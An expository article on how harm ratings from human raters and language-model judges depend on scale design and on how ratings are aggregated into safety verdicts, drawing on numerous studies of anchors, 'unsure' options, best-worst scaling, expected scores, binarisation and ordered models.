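- Fear came up 233 times, most often for violent images. The second most common group was images that the raters themselves had marked as not harmful.
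- Confusion came up in 168 comments, some from people who could not tell what they were looking at.
- Some raters treated a distorted face as a technical fault, while another took one as a sign of pain.
- Some judged the request as well as the picture, although the instructions told them to prioritise the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

Raters also seemed to rank the harms within a single image, so nudity could outweigh a stereotype or violence. The researchers suggest that nudity is easier to identify, while stereotypes seem more a matter of degree. If so, a rater's score may depend on which harm was easiest to notice rather than how much harm the image would do.

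Scores also depended on whom the rater had in mind. On average, 79 per cent of raters gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. The average gap was 0.36 points for men and 0.22 for women. Raters also agreed more about harm to others (0.658 on the study's measure of agreement) than about harm to themselves (0.568), although the study's text states the reverse.

The comments are good evidence that these reasons exist, but they don't reliably show how common the reasons are, because a third of the raters wrote nothing and 90 people left more than 20 comments each. The researchers also used a language model to label the moral concerns in the comments, and found that concerns about care for others, equality and purity went with higher harm scores. That result does not show how many middle scores came from confusion or mixed judgements.

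### Describing every point

The usual remedy for an unclear scale is to anchor each point with a definition or an example. There is little evidence that anchors improve the order of harm scores, because none of these studies compared the same harm scale with and without them. In *PluriHarms*, people rated the clear-cut prompts near the correct ends of the scale, but they would probably have done so without anchors.

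Anchors alone do not make raters consistent. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to rate how positive or negative words and phrases were on a scale from −4 to 4, with example words anchoring both ends and the middle. The same people rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. When a rater's score changed, it moved by 1.27 points on average.

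Labels can also overlap. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* lists a health questionnaire with six labelled points on which only three of the five thresholds were in order, and attributes this to poorly defined categories. Disordered thresholds do not necessarily mean that patients misordered the points.

The best anchors would describe different amounts of the same thing, unlike definitions that move from lasting harm to irreversible harm. It should also help to give each point several examples from different topics, so that raters don't compare insults only with other insults. The numbers beside the anchors need equal care, since negative numbers can change how raters interpret the words.

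### An "unsure" option

An "unsure" option lets people report doubt separately from a middle answer, but studies disagree about how many people choose it instead of the middle. Sturgis and colleagues repeated two of their questions with 2,084 new people and showed half of them a "don't know" option. This raised the share of "don't know" answers by seven percentage points on the question about the European Commission, but it didn't reduce the share of middle answers on either question.

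The option worked better online. Among the Swedish panel members, it cut middle answers about wolves from 41 to 33 per cent. The share of middle answers with only valid reasons rose from 27 to 35 per cent on wolves and from 35 to 46 per cent on benefits. In *Scale sensitive response behavior*, Daniela Wetzelhütter gave 1,282 students at an Austrian university a scale closer to a harm scale, from "not satisfied at all" to "very satisfied". Adding "don't know" reduced the use of the middle point by 7 to 17 percentage points. The reduction was larger among students who had not voted in student elections and so probably knew less about the topic.

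Embarrassment may explain the contrast. Sturgis and colleagues found that people who chose the middle answer to hide their lack of an opinion tended to be more interested in the subject than people who said "don't know". They suspect the middle answer lets people avoid the embarrassment of telling an interviewer they have no opinion. Most harm raters work alone at a screen, so the online results are the better guide. An "unsure" option should make the order of harm scores somewhat more reliable, but many answers from unsure raters will stay in the middle.

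"Unsure" answers are informative about the remaining scores, though analysts often discard them, as the image study did. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) compared 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in the other respondents' confidence. If a fifth of raters are unsure about an output, the analyst should probably treat the other raters' scores with caution too.

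Raters can also record their doubt separately from the score. The guidelines in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which concerns evaluative language, have one column for text that could fit more than one label and another where raters mark that they are unsure of their choice and add a short note. On a harm scale, a separate column for doubt would distinguish a confident 2 from a doubtful one.

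*Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) reports that even expert annotators cannot always tell whether a text is ambiguous or they lack the knowledge to classify it. One "unsure" box with space for a comment may therefore be more reliable than several boxes for different kinds of doubt.

### Separate questions for separate harms

If one rater scores the nudity in an image and another scores the stereotype, separate questions about each harm would make their scores comparable, but more anchors would not. A rater could then give the image a 3 for sexual content and a 1 for stereotyping, and an analyst could test the order of each scale separately.

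*Just a strange pic* recommends asking raters for a main and a secondary harm, and asking separately about harm to themselves and to others. It also suggests separate questions on image quality, though the researchers doubt that raters can fully separate quality from safety. They did not test whether these changes make scores more reliable, but the gap between harm to self and harm to others shows that a single question can mix two judgements.

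When raters score each harm separately, the analyst must still decide whether a 3 for sexual content is worse than a 2 for violence. This is better than having each rater combine the harms by a private rule, because others can criticize a written rule. But the written rule doesn't establish that all the harms belong on a single scale.

### More points, fewer points or no middle

Adding points lets raters record finer differences only if they perceive those differences. Research on reliability is mixed. Sturgis and colleagues describe work by the survey methodologist Duane Alwin, who found three-point scales less reliable than two-point scales and attributed this to the ambiguous middle point. Five-point scales were about as reliable as four-point scales, and seven-point scales were the least reliable. But Kankaraš and Capecchi cite studies in which reliability rose with the number of points.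 The list of health questionnaires includes two with ten unlabelled points that worked badly, and it gives too many categories as one reason.

Removing the middle point mostly hides raters' doubt. A rater who has no opinion must still choose something, so they pick a neighbouring point, and an analyst can no longer tell that answer from a real opinion. In the Austrian experiment, leaving out the middle point changed the balance of the other answers on two of the three sets of questions. The same objection applies to a form with only "safe" and "unsafe", and to merging points after the ratings are collected.

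### Best–worst scaling

Best–worst scaling avoids scale points. A rater sees a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the most harmful and the least harmful. With four outputs, those two choices give the order of every pair except the two outputs the rater didn't pick, or five of the six pairs. An output's score is the number of times raters chose it as most harmful, minus the number of times they chose it as least harmful, divided by the number of times it appeared. An output that appeared in eight sets, and was chosen as most harmful in five and least harmful in one, would score 0.5.

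The method removes differences in leniency and any preference for the middle or ends of the scale. Raters A and B, who gave the same output different scores, would tend to make the same choices here because they see the same severity. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the method with their nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases and found the method more reliable. This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, but it concerns positive and negative language, and harm may be harder to compare.

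Raters who compare outputs still face doubt and mixed features. A rater who knows nothing about laxatives will have to guess, and one who thinks danger to health and bad taste differ in kind must still choose one as the most harmful. If raters handle such cases in the same way, the method will produce a stable ranking whether or not the ranking reflects a single quantity. The scores are also relative, so the least harmful of four outputs may still be dangerous. An evaluator who needs to know which outputs are safe would have to collect absolute ratings for at least some of them.

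## How language-model judges use rating scales

A language-model judge gets its scale in a written prompt and returns a number or a letter. Before it returns a rating, it computes a probability for every possible one. For the diet answer, it might give a 3 a probability of 0.6 and a 4 a probability of 0.3. Researchers can test its ratings for order in the same ways they test human ratings, and they can sometimes read the probabilities too.

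### Nine models rate hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B, rate 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Each model answered all ten questions about a comment at once, with the same wording and answer options the human raters had seen. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the models' answers.

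The table covers the nine questions that have five options each. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This α is unrelated to the α for leniency in the Rasch formula. The table uses the ordinal version, which counts a wide gap between two raters' answers as a bigger disagreement than a narrow one.

| Question | Models' thresholds | Agreement among models | Agreement among people |
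|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | In order | 0.860 | 0.779 |
| Respect | In order | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| Attacks or defends the group | In order | 0.759 | 0.710 |
| Humiliates | In order | 0.820 | 0.635 |
| Insults | One reversal | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| Status | One reversal | 0.734 | 0.542 |
| Dehumanises | No overall order | 0.723 | 0.553 |
| Calls for violence | No overall order | 0.758 | 0.697 |
| Calls for genocide | No overall order | 0.547 | 0.640 |

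On calls for violence, the models' thresholds were disordered, but the models agreed well with one another and their answers ranked the comments much as the human ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.916.

Suppose all nine models answer "strongly agree" when a comment calls for violence and "strongly disagree" when it doesn't, and seldom use the three options in between. They would agree closely because they pick the same end of the scale. The thresholds would be disordered because the middle options are rarely used, as with rater C, who nearly always gave the diet answer a 0 or a 4. This probably explains the results for the violence question, since most comments either call for violence or don't.

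The rank correlation is based on a different coding of the answers. To compare the two scales, Sachdeva and Boudol applied the recoding they had used for the human ratings, which reduces the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two options each. A question with two options has only one threshold, so its thresholds cannot be out of order. Each comment's score also draws on ten questions and nine models, so problems with the middle options of three questions would hardly affect the ranking. The correlation is good evidence that the models order comments as people do, but it provides no evidence about whether they treat "agree" as a milder answer than "strongly agree" on the violence question.

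The agreement figures have a further limit, because they come from a reference set of 70 comments, while the thresholds come from all 5,990.

Sachdeva and Boudol take the disordered thresholds as a sign that the options need merging. But the disorder may only mean that the models rarely used some options, as it may with human raters. On "humiliates", the models' five options had ordered thresholds, whereas the recoding for human raters keeps only three options.

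The models differed from people more clearly in where they placed their scores. All nine were less lenient than the median human rater, but they were less likely to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence or genocide than their general leniency would predict. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88 per cent of both people and models labelled it a call for violence, but 75 per cent of people and only 11 per cent of models labelled it a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally than people do.

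Leniency also depended on the order of the questions in the prompt. Reversing it so that genocide came first made four of the nine models significantly more lenient. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring options fell by nearly half.

Leniency that varies with the subject is more serious than uniform leniency, which leaves the ranking of comments intact. It can make a milder comment about one group score above a harsher comment about another. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall leniency would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily than predicted.

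### Four scales and three prompts

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the rating scale as well as the model and prompt. They combined ten models, four scales and three prompts to make 120 judges, each of which rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale, the middle one added instructions and three scored examples, and the longest also explained each point on the scale.

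Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and fifteen for toxicity, all on a scale from 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff rescaled the judges' scores to that range and compared them with the average human score. In the table, bias is the absolute value of a judge's average difference from the human scores, and error is the average absolute difference on a single sentence. Both are in points on the 1 to 7 range, averaged over the 30 judges that used each rating scale.

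| Judge's scale | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Most judges were close to the human ratings, with an average bias of 0.11 points over both tasks. The exception was toxicity on the −3 to 3 scale, where judges overrated sentences by 0.31 points on average. Changing only the scale could shift a toxicity judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points.

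Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero causes the bias, because a judge may take it to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. A harmless sentence should get a −3, but if the judge gives it a 0, the score becomes a 4 after rescaling, which the human raters' form described as "moderately toxic". One such mistake in every ten sentences would produce a bias of 0.3. The sentiment judges did not show this bias, presumably because a neutral sentence belongs in the middle of a sentiment scale. People also read a scale differently when it has negative numbers.

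More detailed prompts improved the toxicity ratings. From the shortest prompt to the longest, the average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 and the error from 0.68 to 0.50. Most of the drop in bias came from the −3 to 3 scale. On the other three scales, bias fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. Prompt detail made almost no difference to the sentiment ratings.

The finer scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, had smaller errors than the two seven-point scales, at 0.44 against 0.55 over both tasks. Rounding may have contributed to this gap, so it need not mean that the judges perceived finer differences. An average of ten or fifteen human scores is usually a fraction, such as 2.6, which a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot match. By a rough calculation, if errors follow a bell curve and rounding to whole numbers adds an independent error, rounding alone would raise the sentiment error from 0.32 to about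 0.39 and the toxicity error from 0.55 to about 0.60. The actual errors on the 1 to 7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61, so rounding could account for nearly all of the finer scales' advantage over that scale.

### Why another study favours 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues made a different recommendation in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Twelve graduate students and six models each scored 150 items on three scales. The items were drawn equally from six benchmarks, on subjects including toxicity, moral choices and summary quality. The researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement between the average human score and the average model score. The ICC is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one group scores consistently higher, even if both rank the items in the same order.

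| Scale | Agreement, all items | Error as a share of the scale | Agreement, toxicity items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.862 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 | 0.832 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 | 0.834 |

Li and colleagues found the best agreement on the 0 to 5 scale, but they allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give a 3.4 out of 5. They were comparing ranges of numbers, with fineness held roughly constant, so their result doesn't contradict the advantage of finer scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's seven-point judges had to use whole numbers. Both studies are compatible with letting judges give fractional scores.

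Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every judge with the same human ratings, made on a scale from 1 to 7, whereas Li and colleagues had people rate on each scale the models used. Li and colleagues' result for the 0 to 5 scale therefore depends partly on how people used it. Their human raters agreed with one another slightly less on the 0 to 10 scale than on the other two, which may have lowered their agreement with the models on that scale.

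The choice of statistic explains less, because Li and colleagues' error figures, which resemble Vaugrante and Hagendorff's measure, also come out best on the 0 to 5 scale. Only the 0 to 100 scale appears in both studies, so neither tested the other's best scale against its own. Li and colleagues also used older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Mistral 7B.

The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is only 0.013, which could easily be chance with 150 items. But agreement was best on 0 to 100 for similarity between sentences and on 0 to 10 for answers to general questions. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, with small models as judges. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, each range was best at least once. These results give little support for a single best scale, so an evaluator would do better to test a few against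 a sample of human ratings from the task at hand.

### Favoured numbers

Judges often return to the same few numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen ranges in their main experiment and some even more unusual ones in follow-ups, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score of 5 in 78.9 per cent. The judge apparently used 7.0 as full marks, but that score converts to only 80 on a scale from 0 to 100.

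The judge's scores were more consistent across scales when it was told that an excellent answer earns the maximum. Without that instruction, 64.8 per cent of the scores for mathematics answers on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from the same judge's scores on the 0 to 5 scale. With it, the share was 3.2 per cent. For open-ended requests, where quality is more a matter of opinion, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent. None of the tasks concerned harm, but harm ratings probably resemble the open-ended requests more than the mathematics.

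An artificial scale, such as one from 6.2 to 7.2, separates two properties that ordinary scales confuse, the order of the scores and their position. A judge that always gives the best answers 7.0 instead of 7.2 can still rank answers correctly, but it puts the best ones in the wrong position. When Kim and colleagues replaced a 0 to 5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, Gemma-3-4B's scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 for 88 per cent of answers. Yet its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.875, so it still usually scored the right answer higher. This result covers only two levels, right and wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model orders answers correctly between them.

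Clustering harms the ranking when it creates ties. If nearly four in five answers get a 5, the scores don't rank those answers against each other. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), on research-level mathematics, judges from the Qwen family gave most solutions a score near 10 out of 10, while the GPT-OSS judges spread theirs over the scale. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), on AI in various occupations, reports a Llama judge that gave almost only 8s. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 15 Thai law essays on a scale with half-points and gave every one either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses, so it may have detected differences between the essays that its scores didn't reflect.

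### Scoring by the probability of each point

An evaluator can recover some of those differences by using the judge's probabilities. Instead of taking the most likely score, the evaluator multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

expected score = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄

The table applies this to the diet answer and two other outputs.

| Output | p₀ | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Most likely | Expected | Expected, top point numbered 10 |
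|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet answer | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Second output | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Third output | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

The most likely score is 3 for both the diet answer and the second output, although the judge leans towards 4 for one and 2 for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking the most likely score can give different probability distributions the same number, while taking the expected score distinguishes them.

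*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the expected score consistently beat the most likely one, whether judges scored answers singly, in pairs or in lists. The gap narrowed when the judge reasoned step by step first, because it then put nearly all the probability on one score. Liu and colleagues found that expected scores beat single scores in most of their tests. When they trained a small model to predict human ratings from several judges' scores, it reached a rank correlation of 0.31 with expected scores and 0.26 with single scores.

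An expected score is an average, however, so it relies on an interval reading. The diet answer ranks above the second output under any numbering that keeps the points in order, because it is at least as likely to reach every point on the scale. The third output's expected score of 2.8 is also below the diet answer's, but numbering the top point 10 reverses the two. The judge's probabilities for the third output show doubt between harmless and completely harmful, which is lost in the 2.8. An evaluator who needs to know about such doubt should keep the probabilities as well as the expected score.

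Some providers don't disclose the probabilities, or disclose them only for the most likely answers. The evaluator can instead run the judge many times and average the scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* used 64 runs per solution for the GPT-OSS judges. The rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9, even though the prompts changed how high the scores were.

### Yes-or-no questions about harm

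Some evaluators avoid graded scores and ask the judge yes-or-no questions. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) has a judge check each reply against five safety criteria and scores the reply from 0 to 5 by the number it meets. The paper argues that judges answer such questions more consistently and that readers can trace each point to a criterion. But the total gives every failure the same weight. A reply that fails one criterion scores 4 whether the failure is trivial or could lead to a death, so a higher total doesn't always mean less harm.

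A yes-or-no question can still produce a graded score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which concerns the correctness of reasoning, uses the probability that the judge gives to "yes" and notes that a single yes or no discards most of the ranking information in that probability. This is a problem for harm ratings, because a probability of "yes" reflects confidence rather than severity. A judge could be almost certain that a mild insult is harmful and less certain about a dangerous dose of a drug, so the insult would score higher.

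Language-model judges often appear to agree more with people when the scale has two values instead of several. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement between human raters and a judge rose after the researchers reduced graded safety scores to safe or unsafe, with Cohen's κ above 0.8 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Part of such a rise is automatic, because different scores that fall in the same category, such as a 3 and a 4, no longer count as a disagreement.

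High percentage agreement can also be misleading. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge's severity scores for counselling dialogues with yes-or-no verdicts from two experts. Dialogues that the judge scored 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5 counted as harmful. The judge and the experts agreed on 78 to 87 per cent of the dialogues, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. If agreement is 85 per cent and κ is 0.35, the agreement expected by chance is about 77 per cent. Chance agreement is this high when nearly all the items get the same verdict.

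Judges still differ in leniency when a scale has only two values. In a second task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. The judges were 96.5 per cent accurate on average, though the reference verdicts came partly from the judges' own majority vote. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 97 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's. A safety judge that erred like Gemini 3.7 Flash would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss more harm than its accuracy suggests.

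### What agreement statistics can show about order

Krippendorff's α, the ICC and rank correlation all assume that the points on a scale are ordered. They compare raters with one another, and raters can agree for reasons unrelated to severity. For example, if all judges used each point as a label for the same kind of harm rather than a level of severity, α would be close to 1.

An analyst can get some evidence of whether judges treat a scale as ordered by computing both ordinal α and nominal α, which treats every disagreement as equally large. If ordinal α is clearly higher, the disagreements are mostly between neighbouring points, as expected if judges see those points as close together. This evidence is weak because neighbouring labels may also be the easiest to confuse.

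Pooling different tasks can inflate measured agreement. In the study by Li and colleagues, the six models' average scores on the 0 to 5 scale had a reliability (intraclass correlation, or ICC) of 0.944 over all 150 items, but only 0.573 on summaries and 0.632 on answers to general questions. The ICC compares disagreement between raters with differences between items, so benchmarks with large, obvious differences dominate the pooled figure.

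The statistic must also suit the labels. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students label three answers to each prompt, using 0 for harmless answers and ranking the rest from 1 upwards in increasing order of harm. An answer labelled 1 is the least harmful in a set labelled 1, 2 and 3, but the most harmful in a set labelled 0, 0 and 1. The researchers therefore rejected α and rank correlation and used a measure of overlap between rankings, on which 1 is a perfect match. The rankings from three large models scored 0.53 to 0.60 against the students' rankings and 0.70 to 0.79 against one another.

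Models can thus agree with each other because they share rating habits that people don't have. Averaging several models' ratings removes only the habits that differ from model to model. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a group of people rated how harmful 1,580 stereotypical associations were. Individual models' ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.46 to 0.59, and the average of all 23 models correlated at 0.64.

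An evaluator could use monotonic precision area to compare a judge's scores with independent verdicts and find out whether the judge's 3 means more harm than its 2. A judge can rate thousands of outputs, so the evaluator could test each judge separately instead of pooling their scores.

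## How harm ratings become safety verdicts and scores

Evaluators usually have to condense harm ratings from people or language-model judges twice. They turn several ratings of one output into a verdict on that output, and the ratings of many outputs into a score for the whole model. At either stage, they can binarise the ratings, average them, take the highest, or fit a statistical model that treats the levels as ordered. The choice of method can change which of two models appears safer from the same ratings.

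### Two models, two rankings

Suppose an evaluator has ratings from 0 to 4 for 100 outputs from each of two models. Model A has 70 outputs rated 0 and 30 rated 2. Model B has 90 rated 0 and 10 rated 4.

| Conversion | Model A | Model B | Looks worse | Reading it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated 2 or higher | 30% | 10% | A | Ordinal |
| Share rated 3 or higher | 0% | 10% | B | Ordinal |
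| Average, points numbered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | Interval |
| Average, points numbered 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | B | Interval |
| Highest rating | 2 | 4 | B | Ordinal |

The median, the usual summary for ordinal data, is 0 for both models and so doesn't separate them.

With points numbered 0 to 4, the average rating equals the share of outputs rated 1 or higher, plus the share rated 2 or higher, and so on up to the share rated 4. This gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.6 for A and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4 for B. The average therefore gives all four possible cuts equal weight. Renumbering the points as 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 changes the weights to 1, 1, 3 and 5.

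On any numbering that starts at 0, A's average is 0.3 times the value of a 2, and B's is 0.1 times the value of a 4. B is worse on average if a 4 counts as more than three times as harmful as a 2. Most people would say it does if a 2 is a rude answer and a 4 is advice that could kill someone, but they can't derive that judgement from the order of the points.

The order of the points on a scale can be enough to show which of two models has the higher average harm rating. If one model's share of outputs at or above each point is at least as large as the other's, and larger for one or more points, its average is higher under any numbering that keeps the points in order. Here the shares at the four cuts are 30, 30, 0 and 0 per cent for A and 10 per cent at each cut for B. Neither model is worse at every cut, so the order alone can't show which has the higher average.

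Summarizing a model's ratings by the highest one requires no assumption about the spacing between ratings, but it doesn't show how common harm is. The result also depends on sample size. A model that gives an answer rated 4 once in a hundred times has about a 10 per cent chance of showing one in a test of 10 outputs, and a 63 per cent chance in a test of 100. A single careless rating can also decide the result.

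Fitting an ordered model doesn't automatically settle the matter either. An ordered logit with the same thresholds for both language models estimates how far apart they lie in latent severity. For these 200 ratings, it places A higher, because the estimated odds that an output reaches any given level are about 3.2 times as high for A as for B. But it also implies that about 7 per cent of A's outputs and 2 per cent of B's are 4s, when the actual figures are 0 and 10 per cent. The fit is poor because the simple ordered logit assumes that severity varies equally widely in both language models, whereas B's outputs are either harmless or extreme.

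*Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) distinguishes ordinal data, which have only an order, from ordinal models, which are statistical models of such data. Equal spread is an assumption of the model, and A's and B's ratings contradict it. An evaluator would do better to report the estimated share of outputs at each level than a single difference in severity.

### What binarising costs

In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002), four psychologists examine what happens when researchers split a graded variable into "high" and "low". If the variable follows a normal curve, splitting it weakens its correlation with anything else by a known factor:

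correlation after = correlation before × *h* / √(*pq*)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of cases above and below the cut, and *h* is the height of the normal curve at the cut. Splitting at the median multiplies the correlation by 0.798, so a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32. The shared variance falls to 0.637 of its former value. For a test of whether the correlation is zero, the loss is like discarding 36 per cent of the sample.

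The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. The table applies the formula to several cuts, and its last column shows roughly how many binarised outputs an evaluator would need to match 100 graded ones if the correlation is weak.

| Share above the cut | Correlation multiplied by | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 160 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 170 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 290 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 450 |
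| 1% | 0.27 | 1,400 |

This matters for safety work because most models produce unsafe outputs only occasionally. An evaluator testing whether longer conversations lead to worse answers, for example, would learn much more from a graded scale than from a verdict that marks 1 per cent of answers unsafe.

The figures are a rough guide, and they probably overstate how much information is lost when harm ratings are split into two categories. They are based on splitting an exact measurement, but a five-point scale has already lost some of that detail. Harm ratings also tend to cluster at 0 instead of following a normal curve. If nearly all the variation is between 0 and the higher ratings, splitting the scale just above 0 loses little information.

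MacCallum and colleagues give an example with 50 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.30 before any split (p = 0.03), 0.21 after they split one variable at the median (p = 0.15) and 0.06 after they split both. Splitting can also raise the observed correlation by chance. When the true correlation was 0.10, splitting one variable did so in 4,126 of 10,000 samples of 50. A stronger result after binarising is therefore not good evidence that an evaluator was right to binarise.

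Binarising can create spurious effects as well as hide real ones. In another of their examples, two predictors were correlated, but the second added nothing once the analysis included the first. After the researchers split both at the median, the second had a significant effect (p = 0.02). The split left some of the first predictor's influence unaccounted for, and that influence appeared as an effect of the second. Similarly, an evaluator might split requests into harmful and harmless, and into blunt and polite. If harmful requests tend to be blunter, bluntness could appear to make answers worse even if only harmfulness mattered.

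### When averages mislead

Averaging keeps all the levels but relies on the spacing between them. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the points as equally spaced. *Ordinal Models*, an online introduction, puts the number of articles at 68.

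Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can produce three kinds of error: finding a difference that doesn't exist, missing one that does, and getting the direction of a difference wrong. The examples below show how each error can arise. In each model, severity follows a normal curve on the latent dimension, with thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Model | Average latent severity | Standard deviation | Average score |
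|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0.56 |

D and E have the same average severity, but E's average score is three times as high as D's. C is more severe on average than both, yet it scores almost the same as D and much lower than E.

The lowest point on the scale causes all of these errors. Every output below the first threshold scores 0, so E's most harmless outputs can't lower its average any further, while its most harmful ones raise it. The errors occur even though the thresholds are evenly spaced, so equal steps between points wouldn't prevent them.

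A blog post with the same title, *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), describes real ratings of two films. One film had the higher average, but the other came out ahead under an ordered probit model, which resembles the ordered logit but uses a normal curve. The probit model also matched the distribution of ratings much better. Liddell and Kruschke recommend such models for ordinal data. They found that averaging the answers to several ordinal questions doesn't fix the problem, and that no check on the averages reliably reveals it.

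Their argument is weaker for harm than for films, however. A film that some viewers adore and others hate may deserve a middling average, because strong praise can offset strong dislike, but an exceptionally harmless recipe does not offset a dangerous dose of a drug. An evaluator who wants to know how much harm a model does would probably rank E as the worst of the three. E also has the worst average score, so the average of latent severity is the misleading number in this case.

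The top of the scale is a more serious problem for averages. The top rating, 4, has no upper limit on severity, so an answer that could injure one person and an answer that could injure thousands may get the same score. Neither an average nor an ordered model can recover that difference from the ratings alone, and the ordered model can only extrapolate from the distribution it assumes.

### How many outputs an evaluation needs

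The choice between averages and ordered models also affects whether an evaluation can detect a real difference. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested this with simulated ratings of computer-generated text. They fitted ordered probit models to existing ratings of qualities such as fluency and naturalness, to get realistic values for the thresholds and for the variation among raters and texts. They then simulated experiments comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. The difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance.

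For each combination, they ran 100 experiments and counted how often a linear model and an ordered probit model found a significant difference. The ordered probit model did better throughout, especially when the difference was small or the ratings were noisy. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model did with 100.

In the real data, the estimated difference between systems was below three-quarters of a threshold distance for 9 of 12 systems. With 100 texts and 3 ratings each, a researcher would need the ordered model to detect a difference of that size 80 per cent of the time, unless the ratings varied unusually little. Howcroft and Rieser cite a survey which found that a typical study used 100 texts and 4 raters, so many published evaluations were probably too small for the analysis they used.

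The simulations favour the ordered model somewhat, because the researchers generated the ratings from a model of the same kind. Real ratings may not fit such a model as well. The two systems always differed, so the results don't show how often either method would detect a difference between identical systems. None of the texts concerned harm, where most ratings may be 0. The ordered model's advantage may be smaller in a harm evaluation, but there is no sign that it would reverse.

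Ordered models can also be hard to fit. Saakyan and colleagues used linear models for graded safety ratings because ordered models failed to converge when they included all the ways that raters and items varied. They repeated the analysis with simpler ordered models and got the same results. This is a sensible compromise, since an evaluator has less reason to worry that the results depend on the choice of model when both kinds agree.

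### The case for two categories

MacCallum and colleagues allow two possible defences of binarising, and both can apply to harm. The first is that the thing being measured really has only two values, so the discarded detail is just error. The second is that the detail is real, but some benefit makes up for losing it.

The strongest reason for using two categories is that a safety filter can only block an answer or let it through. If it blocks both 3s and 4s, the difference between them doesn't affect what it does. Someone evaluating the filter needs to know how often answers cross the boundary between allowed and blocked. Even then, it is better to collect graded ratings and apply the cutoff at the end. A company that later decides to block 2s as well can apply the new cutoff to its old ratings, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the verdicts.

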